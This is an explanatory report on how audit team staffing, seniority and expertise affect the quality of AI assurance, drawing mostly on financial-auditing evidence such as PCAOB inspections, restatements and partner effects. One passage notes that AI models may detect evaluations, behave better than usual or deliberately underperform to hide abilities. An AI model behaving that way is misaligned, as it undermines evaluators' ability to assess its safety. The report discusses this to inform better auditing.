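# How staffing and expertise levels affect the quality of AI oversight

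## What AI assurance work involves and how audit teams are organised

AI assurance is the work of checking whether claims about an AI system, or about its developer's safety practices, are true, and giving other people grounds to rely on the answer. A developer might claim that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, or that a committee reviews the risks of every release. Customers, insurers and governments mostly cannot test such claims themselves, so they depend on assurance teams, which differ in seniority, specialist knowledge, workload and turnover. If two teams have the same access to the same model and use the same methods, how much does it matter who is on each team, how busy they are and how long they stay?

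Hardly anyone has measured how staffing and expertise affect the quality of AI oversight. Most claims about how to staff it draw on financial auditing, in which outside accountants check companies' accounts. That field has decades of records on who did the work and what they missed.

### Terms and settings

The terms used in AI assurance are not yet settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or an organisation. An audit, which can involve both, is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It aims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.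 In a frontier AI audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a leading AI developer's safety and security claims. An evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often with a narrower remit than an auditor. For example, an evaluator might establish that a model can write working attack code but not examine who in the company decides whether to release the model.

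*Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a statement of purpose from the evaluator Apollo Research, describes five kinds of audit, which cover the model itself, the design of training runs, plans for deployment, security, and the governance of the institutions involved. Few people could be good at all five, and Apollo Research thought cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies might handle the security audits best.

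Assurance work takes place in three settings. In-house teams at AI companies have the most access, but they work for the organisation they are checking. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Apollo Research adds that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid seeming to slow everyone down.

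Outside evaluators and auditors, whether for-profit or non-profit, are more independent but usually have less access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share non-public material with them typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the outsiders publish.

Government institutes are the third setting. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues would still rather not rely on governments alone to have the technical expertise, capacity and agility for this work, a concern that is largely about staffing.

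Comparing teams from different settings is a poor way to learn about the effects of staffing, because access and incentives vary so much between settings. An in-house team may find twice as many problems as an outside team just because it had more access.

### One check from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an audit team sets out to check a developer's claim that its coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on a user's computer, never uses passwords it comes across there.

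The team first scopes the audit by deciding exactly what to test. If it includes only the agent's standard tools, no test will reveal bad behaviour that appears only with the extra tools many customers use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a system as if it represented the whole. Financial auditors face a similar problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, uses the example of money that customers owe. An auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will never learn about debts that nobody entered.

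Then the team gathers evidence by building test environments, running the agent a few hundred times, reading the company's incident logs and interviewing its engineers. A rare behaviour may not turn up in a few hundred runs. More runs would help with that, but not with a badly set up environment in which the agent crashes before it reaches the password.

In the analysis, someone reads the transcripts and may fail to recognise a problem they contain. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a misstatement (an error or fraud in the accounts) because he fails to recognise it in a document in front of him. In the invented case, a tester sees the agent open a configuration file and, forty steps later, log in to a database. Whether she connects the two depends on what she knows and perhaps on how many transcripts she has already read that day.

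A more senior person then reviews the work and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but mostly sees what the team wrote down and what its junior members thought worth raising. If the tester marked a transcript as normal, the reviewer has little reason to open it.

The audit team writes its report last, and findings can still be weakened at this stage. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers who have only public information cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld negative results. They want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Resisting pressure from an unhappy client probably takes some seniority. If the developer updates the agent a week later, the report may also describe a version that is no longer in use.

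A mistake early in this sequence is much harder to repair than a late one, because a good reviewer can fix a badly worded conclusion but is unlikely to notice a missing test that the team never thought to run.

### Who does what in a financial audit

An engagement is one audit of one client for one period, and the engagement team carries it out. The team is organised as a pyramid. Junior staff do most of the detailed work, such as inspecting documents, confirming balances and testing the client's internal checks. Middle managers, mainly managers, senior managers and directors, run the engagement day to day, review the juniors' work and pass difficult questions upward. The engagement partner leads the engagement and is responsible for the audit opinion.

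Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, supervisors must tell team members what each procedure is for and direct them to report significant issues to their superiors. They then check whether the team did and documented the work, whether it achieved its purpose and whether the results support the conclusions. How closely they supervise should depend on the client's size and complexity, the risks, the task, and the knowledge, skill and ability of the person doing it. The partner can delegate much of this to managers but keeps primary responsibility. The partner must also personally review enough of the file to determine that the important judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the opinion.

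This arrangement relies on junior staff to raise significant issues, but they will not raise an issue that they do not recognise as significant.

A quality reviewer from outside the team reviews its main judgments before the firm issues the report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer must be competent enough to have led the engagement and may not make decisions for the team. Anyone who led either of the client's two previous audits is ineligible, except at certain exempt firms. The reviewer talks to the team, reads selected documents and decides whether to approve the report. The firm cannot let the client use the report without that approval. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) lists deficiencies that include reviewers without the necessary competence or knowledge, and audits that had no quality review.

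Senior people supply few of the hours in a financial audit. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 US listed clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The median engagement partner worked 293 hours, or 4.5 percent of the total for the median client, and the median quality reviewer worked 51. An average partner led the audits of two listed companies and five other organisations, and managed more than 23,000 staff hours a year. People below the partner therefore do most of the checking, and much of what the partner knows about a client comes from what they report.

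The mix of ranks also varies with the client. *Team Composition and Labor Allocation in Audit Teams* (2019), *Team Composition and Labor Allocation in Audit Teams* (2019)

 covers 908 engagements at a large Swedish audit firm, with hours for seven ranks. Compared with private clients, listed companies got more work from the higher ranks and less from the lower ones.

### The audit risk model

Auditors do not promise certainty. Under IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants, they aim for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially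 misstated, and auditors often write it as a product:

*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Inherent risk is how prone an item in the accounts is to material misstatement, ignoring the company's internal checks. Control risk is the chance that those checks fail to prevent or catch the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it.

The PCAOB illustrates this with an example in which inherent risk is at its maximum, 100 percent. The company's checks would stop a material misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50 percent, and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10, meaning the auditor can miss no more than one in ten of the misstatements that get past the company's checks. If a stretched or inexperienced team misses two in ten, audit risk doubles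 to 10 percent, although nothing about the company has changed.

Staffing acts on the last term. Inherent and control risk belong to the company and exist whether or not an auditor turns up. Detection risk, according to the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, depends on how effective the procedures are and on whether the auditor applies them with due care. IFAC is more explicit about people. Proper assignment of staff, supervision and review all make it less likely that an auditor will choose the wrong procedure, misapply the right one or misread the result. (A weak team can also misjudge the first two risks, conclude that the client is safe and do too little work.)

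An auditor can use sampling theory to calculate how likely a sample of a given size is to leave out the bad items, but not how likely the auditor is to look at a bad item and fail to recognise it. In a footnote to its worked figures, the PCAOB assumes that this second risk is negligible, given the firm's quality controls. How much staffing matters depends almost entirely on whether that assumption holds, and for which teams.

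Overlapping tests do not necessarily reduce detection risk as much as planned. In another of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor reaches the 10 percent target for detection risk with two layers of testing, one that misses 30 percent of misstatements and a second that misses 33 percent of those that remain. If the same person runs both tests with the same blind spot, in the worst case the second catches nothing that the first missed. Detection risk is then 30 percent, and audit risk is 15 percent instead of the planned 5 percent.

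The audit risk model applies fairly well to AI by analogy. Inherent risk is the chance that an AI model has a dangerous flaw, control risk is the chance that the developer's own testing and safeguards fail to deal with it, and detection risk is the chance that the outside auditor misses it. For the outside auditor, an understaffed in-house team at the developer therefore raises control risk. Nobody has good numbers for these risks in AI. Even in accounting, auditors rely on judgment to assess them, and IFAC does not claim that auditors can measure them precisely.

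### Why the evidence comes from accounting

Financial auditing is useful for studying whether staffing matters because it has separate records of who did the work and how good the work was. Firms log hours by person and rank because they bill for them. *The Economics of Audit Production* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger, 2024) could therefore separate the time and experience of the lead partner, the quality reviewer and the other experienced members of the team, a group that includes additional partners as well as middle managers. Quality can be judged from two sources: companies sometimes have to correct accounts that an auditor had approved, and a regulator re-examines a portion of audits and records where the evidence fell short.

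Gipper and colleagues found that firms spend more hours on high-risk clients, so a comparison that ignores risk could make extra staffing look harmful, just as hospitals with the most doctors can have the sickest patients.

AI assurance has no comparable record. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB.

### Where AI differs

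Several differences limit how far results from accounting apply.

- AI has no settled standards. A financial auditor compares the accounts with a published framework and has a definition of what is large enough to matter. An AI team often has to decide what counts as a problem before it can look for one. That probably makes expertise more valuable than it is in accounting, and it certainly makes good work harder to recognise afterwards.

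- The systems change quickly. Last year's accounts describe a year that is over, whereas an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Technical knowledge from a previous engagement goes stale sooner. Knowledge of how a company makes its decisions should last longer, since governance and safety culture move more slowly.

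- Few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues count expanding the supply of auditors, without letting quality slip, among the field's most urgent problems, and they suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the necessary range of skills. The shortage also holds back research, because nobody can yet compare thousands of AI engagements the way Gipper and colleagues compared financial ones.

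- False alarms may matter more. IFAC leaves them out of audit risk altogether, on the grounds that auditors seldom declare sound accounts to be misstated. In AI testing, strange behaviour in an artificial scenario can look sinister and mean very little, so a weak team could plausibly err in both directions.

- Models may notice that they are under test. A ledger stays the same when an auditor opens it, but a model may behave better than usual, or hide an ability, if it picks up signs of an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to become more likely as systems grow more capable. The nearest thing in accounting is fraud, and IFAC warns that ordinary procedures may not work against people who collude to forge documents. An AI tester who sees no bad behaviour has to work out whether the model is safe or has recognised the test, and experience with accounts offers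 little guidance on how to do that.

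## How researchers measure whether an audit missed something

When auditors miss a problem, they approve the accounts just as they would if there were no problem, and nobody can tell the difference until something else reveals it. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, in *The State of Audit Quality*, call this a measurability paradox, because anyone who already knew the true state of the accounts would not need an audit. Studies of staffing therefore use indirect measures of missed problems, and the choice of measure can change the results.

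### Restatements

The most direct evidence that an audit missed something is a restatement, a company's later correction of published accounts. In the most serious kind, a "Big R" restatement, the company also warns investors to stop relying on the old figures. A "little r" revision corrects the old figures without that warning. An out-of-period adjustment records the correction in the current year's accounts and leaves the old ones unchanged. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, examined 1,875 sets of annual accounts from US listed companies. About 1.2 percent later had a Big R restatement, 3.3 percent a revision and 3.4 percent an adjustment. Managers have some discretion over which type of correction they use, and good reasons to prefer the less visible ones.

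A Big R restatement is strong evidence that the auditor approved accounts that were wrong. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the accounts were right, because three things have to happen before a restatement appears:

*restatement rate = share of accounts misstated before the audit × share of those the auditor misses × share of the misses that later come to light*

If 10 percent of accounts contain a misstatement, auditors miss 30 percent of those, and half of the misses later surface, the restatement rate is 1.5 percent. The rate is also 1.5 percent if only 5 percent of accounts contain a misstatement but auditors miss 60 percent of those, with half of the misses still surfacing.

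Doxey and colleagues found that Big R restatements eventually affected about 8.5 percent of US listed companies' accounts for 2005, under 5 percent by 2007 and 1 to 2 percent in the most recent years. They treat 5 percent as the acceptable error rate and conclude that audit quality is at a historic high.

Estimates of how many misstatements never surface vary widely. Doxey and colleagues cite a study of companies that lost their auditor when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. The study implied that 41 percent of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before then. In an anonymous survey of executives, none admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly, but an indirect method that hid each person's answer put the rate at 12.4 percent over five years, with a margin of error from about 1 to 24 percent.

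Doxey and colleagues doubt that many errors stay hidden. They argue that new finance chiefs, new audit partners, recessions and short sellers all tend to expose old errors. They also note that PCAOB inspectors judged 4,412 audits deficient between 2004 and 2021, but the inspections led to only 233 restatements. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because inspectors examine parts of the auditor's file and do not audit the company again.

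Restatements are also rare, which makes the effect of staffing hard to detect. Suppose better staffing cut missed errors by a third. In two groups of 1,000 audits, that might mean 10 restatements in the better-staffed group and 15 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three.

### Discretionary accruals

Because restatements are rare, many studies use discretionary accruals, which can be estimated for almost every company in every year. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales on credit, and they involve estimates that managers can skew. Researchers run a regression on companies in the same industry and year to predict each company's accruals, typically from its sales growth and its property and equipment. They attribute the difference between reported and predicted accruals to managers' choices. If the model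 predicts accruals of 4 percent of assets and the company reports 7 percent, discretionary accruals are 3 percent of assets. Researchers treat an unusually large difference as an indirect sign of weak auditing.

The leftover also contains everything else the model fails to predict, including the legitimate peculiarities of an unusual business. Doxey and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who finds it implausible that academics with a formula can spot manipulation that auditors, boards and short sellers have all missed. Beyer and colleagues add that a bad figure may reflect the client's wish to flatter its results, the auditor's laxity or both, a problem that also applies to restatements. Since every company has some discretionary accruals, it makes little sense to ask how common they are. A small average difference between two groups of audits is also hard to translate into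 a number of missed errors.

### Undetected weaknesses in internal controls

Auditors of larger US listed companies also give an opinion on internal controls, the company's own checks on its accounts. When a company restates its accounts, researchers can see whether the auditor had reported a serious weakness in those controls at the time. If the auditor called the controls sound and the company later concedes that they were not, the auditor probably missed something.

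This measure is closer to the auditor's own work than the restatement is, but researchers can seldom observe it until an error has surfaced, so it is at least as rare. It misses bad controls that have not yet let an error through. Hindsight also affects it, because once an error is public, it is hard to argue that the control meant to stop it was working.

### PCAOB inspection findings

A PCAOB inspector reviews part of an audit file to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. If not, the PCAOB lists the audit in Part I.A of the firm's inspection report. These findings are common enough for statistical work, reaching 46 percent of inspected audits across all firms in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

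Inspections can catch bad work that happened to do no harm. Doxey and colleagues describe an auditor who does nothing, signs a standard opinion and is right only because the company's accounts were fine. Restatements would not reveal that failure because there was no error to correct, but an inspector would see that the audit file contained no work.

An inspection finding does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Among the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the six largest US firms in 2025, there was one restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). Some findings may concern only paperwork. One company director told Doxey and colleagues that inspectors can always find something an audit team could have documented better.

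### Firms' internal reviews

Audit firms also re-examine some of their own finished audits. Outsiders rarely see the results, and there is no public failure rate to compare with the PCAOB's. Downey, Boland and Bedard, in *The Role of Engagement Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*, obtained internal review results from the PCAOB for the parts of US companies' audits done by affiliated firms abroad.

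Internal reviewers were more likely to find deficiencies when the engagement was less profitable, used more non-US labour or came from a firm with fewer professionals. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find them when the engagement was more profitable and the firm had served the client for longer. A researcher would therefore blame thin resources for poor audits if they used the internal reviews, but commercial incentives if they used the PCAOB's findings. The two groups may notice different faults, so a staffing result based on only one source deserves some caution.

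### Errors in the audit report

Beyer and colleagues used a much simpler measure, looking for mistakes in the audit report itself, the short public document in which the auditor gives an opinion. Several people on the team are supposed to read each report, but 8.2 percent contained an error. Some left out required content, such as the firm's signature, and others had misspellings such as "interal".

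This measure is attractive because the client plays no part in the mistake. Beyer and colleagues found that companies whose audit reports had errors were more likely to make out-of-period adjustments later, but they found no significant link with restatements or revisions. Partners with above-average error rates also had more out-of-period adjustments at their other clients, though that result was borderline (p = 0.053). Report errors therefore seem to partly reflect the quality of review, at least for smaller misstatements, but a good reviewer might also miss a typo while concentrating on the client's riskiest estimates. The measure may also become less useful, since a firm can now have a language model proofread its reports without improving its audits.

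### Why good staffing can look harmful

Even a perfect record of misses would not settle whether staffing matters, because Gipper and colleagues found that risky clients get more hours, and these clients may also get more senior staff. In the invented figures below, a firm carries out 200 audits and every miss later becomes known.

| Clients | Senior-heavy teams | Junior-heavy teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
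| Hard | 16 misses in 80 audits (20%) | 6 misses in 20 audits (30%) |
| Easy | 1 miss in 20 audits (5%) | 8 misses in 80 audits (10%) |
| All | 17 misses in 100 audits (17%) | 14 misses in 100 audits (14%) |

Senior-heavy teams do better with both hard and easy clients, but they look worse overall because they took most of the hard ones. If each kind of team had audited 50 hard clients and 50 easy ones, the senior-heavy teams would have missed problems in 12.5 percent of audits and the junior-heavy teams in 20 percent.

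The simplest remedy is for researchers to control for difficulty by comparing clients of similar size, debt, profitability and so on. This accounts only for difficulty recorded in a database, which would not include a partner's hunch that the finance director is lying. Causation can also run backwards within a single engagement, with problems affecting staffing, if a team finds something odd and the firm adds senior managers in response.

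Comparisons within one firm remove differences in training and methods between firms. Following the same client over several years also removes the effect of anything about the client that stays constant. Changes at the client can still distort the comparison. For example, a big acquisition can make the accounts harder to audit and also prompt the audit firm to strengthen the team.

An instrument is something that changes staffing for reasons unrelated to the client. Parental leave might be one. Suppose that when a manager goes on leave, managers' share of the hours on the engagement falls from 30 to 25 percent, and the share of audits with inspection findings rises from 20 to 22 percent. Dividing the second change by the first gives an estimated increase of 0.4 percentage points in audits with findings for each point drop in managers' share of hours. This calculation assumes that leave affects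 the audit only through managers' hours. In practice, leave also breaks up a team that knew the client, so the estimate would mix two staffing effects. Instruments without a flaw like this are hard to find.

Inspection findings need a further correction, because the PCAOB picks most audits by risk and only some at random, as Ho and Flook note in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. If inspectors pick an audit when either the client looks risky or the team looks understaffed, the well-staffed teams they inspect will mostly be those with risky clients, and good staffing will again look harmful.

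Downey and colleagues used the Heckman model, a standard way to correct for the fact that audits aren't picked for inspection at random. It first estimates how likely each audit was to be picked, then uses that estimate to adjust the comparison of results. It works best when some factor affects the chance of inspection but not the quality of the audit. Without such a factor, the adjustment depends heavily on statistical assumptions that nobody can check. The selection rule may also change soon. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to draw on the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky.

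### The dispute over inspection findings

People disagree about what a high rate of findings means. A former PCAOB chair called the 46 percent rate "unacceptably high", whereas Doxey and colleagues think audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. Both could be right if auditors lacked sufficient evidence in nearly half of a deliberately risky selection of audits, but most of the companies had prepared correct accounts anyway. The inspectors' view is arguably more useful for questions about staffing, because it bears on whether the team would have caught an error if there had been one.

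The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the US auditing profession, warns that findings may not represent a firm's audits as a whole and may not be comparable between firms or years. It also describes the latest decline in findings as "meaningful progress", which is hard to reconcile with its warning about comparing years.

That decline is very large. Ho and Flook give the share of inspected audits with Part I.A findings at the six largest US firms, of which the first four are known as the Big Four:

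| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In September 2026 a post on Columbia Law School's blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, put the odds at 1 in 14,000 that the Big Four's latest fall in deficient audits was due to chance. Inspectors looked at 64 audits per firm in 2025, and the combined total of deficient audits fell from about 50 to about 20, so chance is a poor explanation. But the calculation cannot show whether the audits improved, the selection of audits changed, or the inspectors became more lenient.

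The post suggests leniency as an explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of that board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The four reports also came out months later than the year before, with dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, but it acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

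Other records confirm that the PCAOB was changing. It had 864 staff in December 2025 and expected to have 817 a year later, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Its chief auditor was due to leave in July 2026 after 17 years, as Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*. Enforcement also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 auditing actions completed in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

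But Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) shows that the PCAOB was already reporting fewer flaws in September 2025, months before the new board members took office. The acting chair credited the firms' efforts. The planned cut of 47 posts in 2026 cannot have affected inspections done in 2025, though it could have affected what happened to the draft reports. The Big Four's rate was also only 12 percent in 2020, so 8 percent is less unusual than it looks in a series starting in 2022.

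The wider pattern is ambiguous. Jha (2026) reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that the rate across all inspected firms fell from 38 to 23 percent. Smaller US firms outside the global networks also improved sharply, which counts against inspectors favouring only the Big Four but would fit inspectors becoming more lenient overall. However, the rate for the networks' non-US firms rose from 24 to 26 percent, whereas more lenient inspections should have lowered it too.

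EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, and Deloitte cited an approach that combines its people with AI. Neither firm offered evidence to separate the effect of these changes from that of the inspector. In October 2026 Logothetis said the PCAOB was still working out what had produced the results.

The rate of findings depends on both the quality of the audits and the share of deficient audits that inspectors catch. If a quarter of the inspected audits were deficient in both years, inspectors who caught 80 percent of them would report a rate of 20 percent, and inspectors who caught 32 percent would report 8 percent. Researchers can't rule this out from the published rates. They can compare audits inspected in the same year, but that solves the problem only if the inspectors became more lenient towards every firm equally. They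 can also check the findings against restatements, though these take time to appear. Doxey and colleagues found that misstatements went uncorrected for about a year and a half on average, so any effect on the accounts behind the 2025 inspections should start to show by 2027.

### What AI auditing has instead

Incidents are the closest AI equivalent to financial restatements, since AI developers do not publish anything like accounts that they must later restate. If a model causes harm of a kind that an audit was supposed to rule out, the audit probably missed something. But serious incidents are rare, and whether one happens depends on how many people use the model and for what. An incident may also involve a feature that was outside the audit's scope.

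Other people may find a flaw before it does harm, for instance when an academic gets a model to do something its auditor had said it would not do. Such discoveries should be more common than serious incidents, but people search popular models more thoroughly, so their auditors could look worse for that reason alone. An update may also have introduced the flaw after the audit, or someone may have found it with a technique that did not exist when the audit was done.

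Repeat audits would be more informative. Suppose two teams independently examine the same version of a model. Team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Team A found 10 of team B's 15 flaws, so its estimated detection rate is about 67 percent. Team B found 10 of team A's 20, so its rate is about 50 percent. If A's 20 flaws are two-thirds of the total, there are about 30, of which the two teams together have found 25. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. The method assumes that each team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other team found it. If both teams catch the obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones, their findings will overlap heavily and both estimated detection rates will be too high.

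Researchers can plant flaws in a model and directly calculate the share that an audit finds. However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

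## Which ranks of auditor make an audit better

The engagement partner approves the audit opinion and takes the blame if it is wrong, so it is natural to expect a better audit from a more senior leader. When Christensen and colleagues (2016) asked auditors and investors about audit quality, both groups thought the auditors' characteristics might matter most. But investors can rarely assess the rest of the team, because the partner is usually the only member whose name is public.

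If the guess is right, audits should get better when the partner puts in more hours or has more years of experience.

### Partners and middle managers at US audit firms

Aobdia and colleagues tested this with confidential PCAOB data on who did what in each audit. In the working-paper version of their study, neither the lead partner's time nor experience was linked to how effective the audit was. Audits were more effective when the other experienced team members, mostly middle managers, put in more time and had more experience.

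The published version makes a slightly softer claim, which leaves room for partners to contribute something. Aobdia and colleagues find that audits were more effective when the team had more expertise on the particular client and did a larger share of its work in the early phases. Middle managers' expertise and early work explain more of the difference than those of the lead partner and the reviewing partner.

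Partners' hours may improve audit quality even though no link between the two was found. Partners tend to step in when an audit is going badly, which could hide any benefit from their extra hours. They also don't differ much in experience. Everyone who leads a listed company's audit has had a long career, and going from 18 years of experience to 22 probably changes less than going from three to seven.

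The positive result for middle managers is harder to dismiss. If firms send extra managers to their riskiest clients, managers will look less useful than they are, but the link still appears. Managers could also look more useful than they are, because prosperous clients with tidy accounts may be more willing to pay for managers' time.

*The Association between Audit Manager and Auditor-In-Charge Experience, Effort, and Risk Responsiveness* (2018) reports contrary evidence from engagements at two mid-tier firms, which are smaller than the Big Four. It measures risk responsiveness, meaning how well a team identifies the client's risks and adjusts its work to them. Teams did better when the partner had worked with the client before and supplied a larger share of the effort. A manager's experience with the client helped only when the client was unlisted. The manager's general and industry experience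 made no detectable difference, and neither did the experience of the auditor-in-charge, who runs the daily fieldwork.

The two studies may disagree because the firms differ. A partner at a mid-tier firm with small clients is probably closer to the detailed work than one at a large firm. The studies also measure different outcomes, which may matter because partners plan how to respond to a risk, while the people below them do much of the work of finding errors. Both explanations are guesses. But in both studies, experience with the particular client helps, and neither gives much evidence that general seniority does.

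There is little other evidence to settle the matter. Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Reviewing the literature on audit teams*, found only 79 relevant studies from 1999 to 2023, and 35 were experiments, partly because firms seldom let researchers see data on their teams. One study in the review linked a larger number of senior auditors to better audits. Another found that teams with more experienced staff issued their reports sooner.

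Quality reviewers are also senior people. The PCAOB staff's *Engagement Quality Review* examined what happened after AS 1220, the PCAOB's standard on these reviewers' work, took effect. It found that reviewers got involved earlier and spent longer on their reviews, and it found some signs that audits improved. The added hours were tiny compared with the total for an audit, so if the reviewers caused the improvement, they did it with little extra work. The staff do not claim that the reviewers caused it, and other things may have changed over the same years.

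A regulator that adds the hours of different ranks together could easily miss the difference between them. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) set out a measure that combined partners' and managers' hours as a share of the total. The PCAOB reasoned that senior people who have little time relative to the staff under them may not supervise and review the work properly. That is sensible, but an audit with 200 partner hours and 1,000 manager hours would get the same score as one with 600 of each, if their total hours were equal.

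### Higher fees and earlier work

Better audits cost more. Aobdia and colleagues found that expertise on the client and early work were both associated with higher fees, and that middle managers accounted for more of the difference in fees than partners did, as they did for the difference in effectiveness.

The median figures from Gipper and colleagues imply an audit of roughly 6,500 hours. Moving 5 percent of those hours from junior staff to managers would shift 325 hours, more than the median partner spends on the whole engagement. If a manager's hour costs $150 more than a junior's (an invented figure), the change would add about $49,000 to the bill.

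It is unclear whether anyone involved in setting the fee wants to pay for more of the audit managers' time. Gimbar, a former auditor who interviewed junior audit staff about their dealings with clients, told Insight Magazine that the client's management pays the auditor, although the auditor works for investors. A finance director who pays for more of the audit managers' time makes the auditor more likely to find mistakes in the director's own accounts.

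Early work probably helps because some evidence is available only once. If a team discovers in October that a client's stock records are unreliable, it can send extra people to count the stock on the last day of the financial year. If it finds out in February, after the year has ended, it must work backwards from later counts. But some of the link may come from the clients, since orderly companies can hand over their records earlier.

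### Evidence that individual partners matter

Research on UK listed companies seems to contradict the American findings. In *The Relative Importance of Auditor Characteristics Versus Client Factors*, Cameran, Campa and Francis (2020) compared how much of the variation in audit quality comes from the client, the audit firm, the office and the partner. They measured quality by discretionary accruals, restatements and going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a company may not survive. They treated more warnings as a sign of a better audit.

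The method starts with a model that predicts each outcome from the client's characteristics, then adds a separate adjustment, called a fixed effect, for every firm, office and partner. A partner's fixed effect measures how much better or worse that partner's audits turn out than the rest of the model predicts.

Francis (2022) reports in *Going Big, Going Small, Strategies for Researching Audit Quality* that client characteristics accounted for about two-thirds of the variation that the models could explain. Partners accounted for around 25 percent, offices for 6 to 9 percent and audit firms for only 1 to 4 percent. Francis had believed that firms and offices mattered most and that differences between people were relatively unimportant, but these results changed his mind.

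Partners account for 25 percent of the variation the models explain, so their share of the total variation is smaller. If a model explained a fifth of the differences in accruals between companies, partners would account for 5 percent of the total. Partner effects are also easy to overestimate. If UK partners have only about two listed clients each, as American partners do, a partner's fixed effect will partly reflect what is unusual about those two companies. But Cameran and colleagues tried several statistical methods, including one that discards variables that add little, and partners were the most important auditor-related factor every time.

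They also tested whether a partner's age, experience, workload or gender explained the differences. None of these was significant after controlling for the firm and the office. The British and American results therefore agree on experience. It seems to matter which partner leads the audit, but the partner's seniority does not help to predict the result.

Suppose two partners each have 20 years of experience and spend 300 hours on an audit. One picks capable managers, visits them often and makes it easy for juniors to bring bad news. The other takes whichever managers are free and reads the file the night before signing. The two partners are identical in a study that measures partners by their time and experience, but they may differ widely in one that gives each partner a fixed effect, and part of that difference will come from their managers.

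Francis reads the results similarly. He attributes them to "partner-led engagement teams", and says that researchers don't yet know what about partners and their teams makes the difference. To find out, he and his colleagues have surveyed 1,608 partners and managers at the ten largest Dutch audit firms about their personalities, skills and ways of leading. Researchers could also separate the partner's effect from the team's by studying cases where only one of them changes, such as when the rules force a partner to rotate off a client.

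Some of Francis's other research suggests that partners improve audits more when they live near the client. About a third of US listed companies have an audit partner who lives more than 100 kilometres away. Francis, Golshan and Hallman found that the further away the partner lived, the more likely the accounts were to contain a misstatement and the larger the discretionary accruals were. Distant partners are more common at very large companies and in industries with complex accounting, so their audits may be harder. But the effect was weaker where the partner could take a direct flight to the client, and whether there is a direct flight has little to do with how hard the accounts are to audit.

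Another finding in Francis's lecture is that audits are better in cities with a more highly educated workforce. The lower ranks may explain this, because an audit office hires its juniors and managers from the local labour market. But the client's accountants come from the same market, so the accounts may have been better before the auditors arrived.

### Reviewers depend on what the fieldwork recorded

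Partners and managers mostly see what their juniors wrote down. A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

*P = c × [1 − (1 − m)(1 − p)]*

P is the chance that the audit catches a particular problem, and c is the chance that the fieldwork records the evidence of it. If the evidence is there, the manager recognises the problem with probability m and the partner with probability p. Both of them miss it with probability (1 − m)(1 − p), so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them recognises it.

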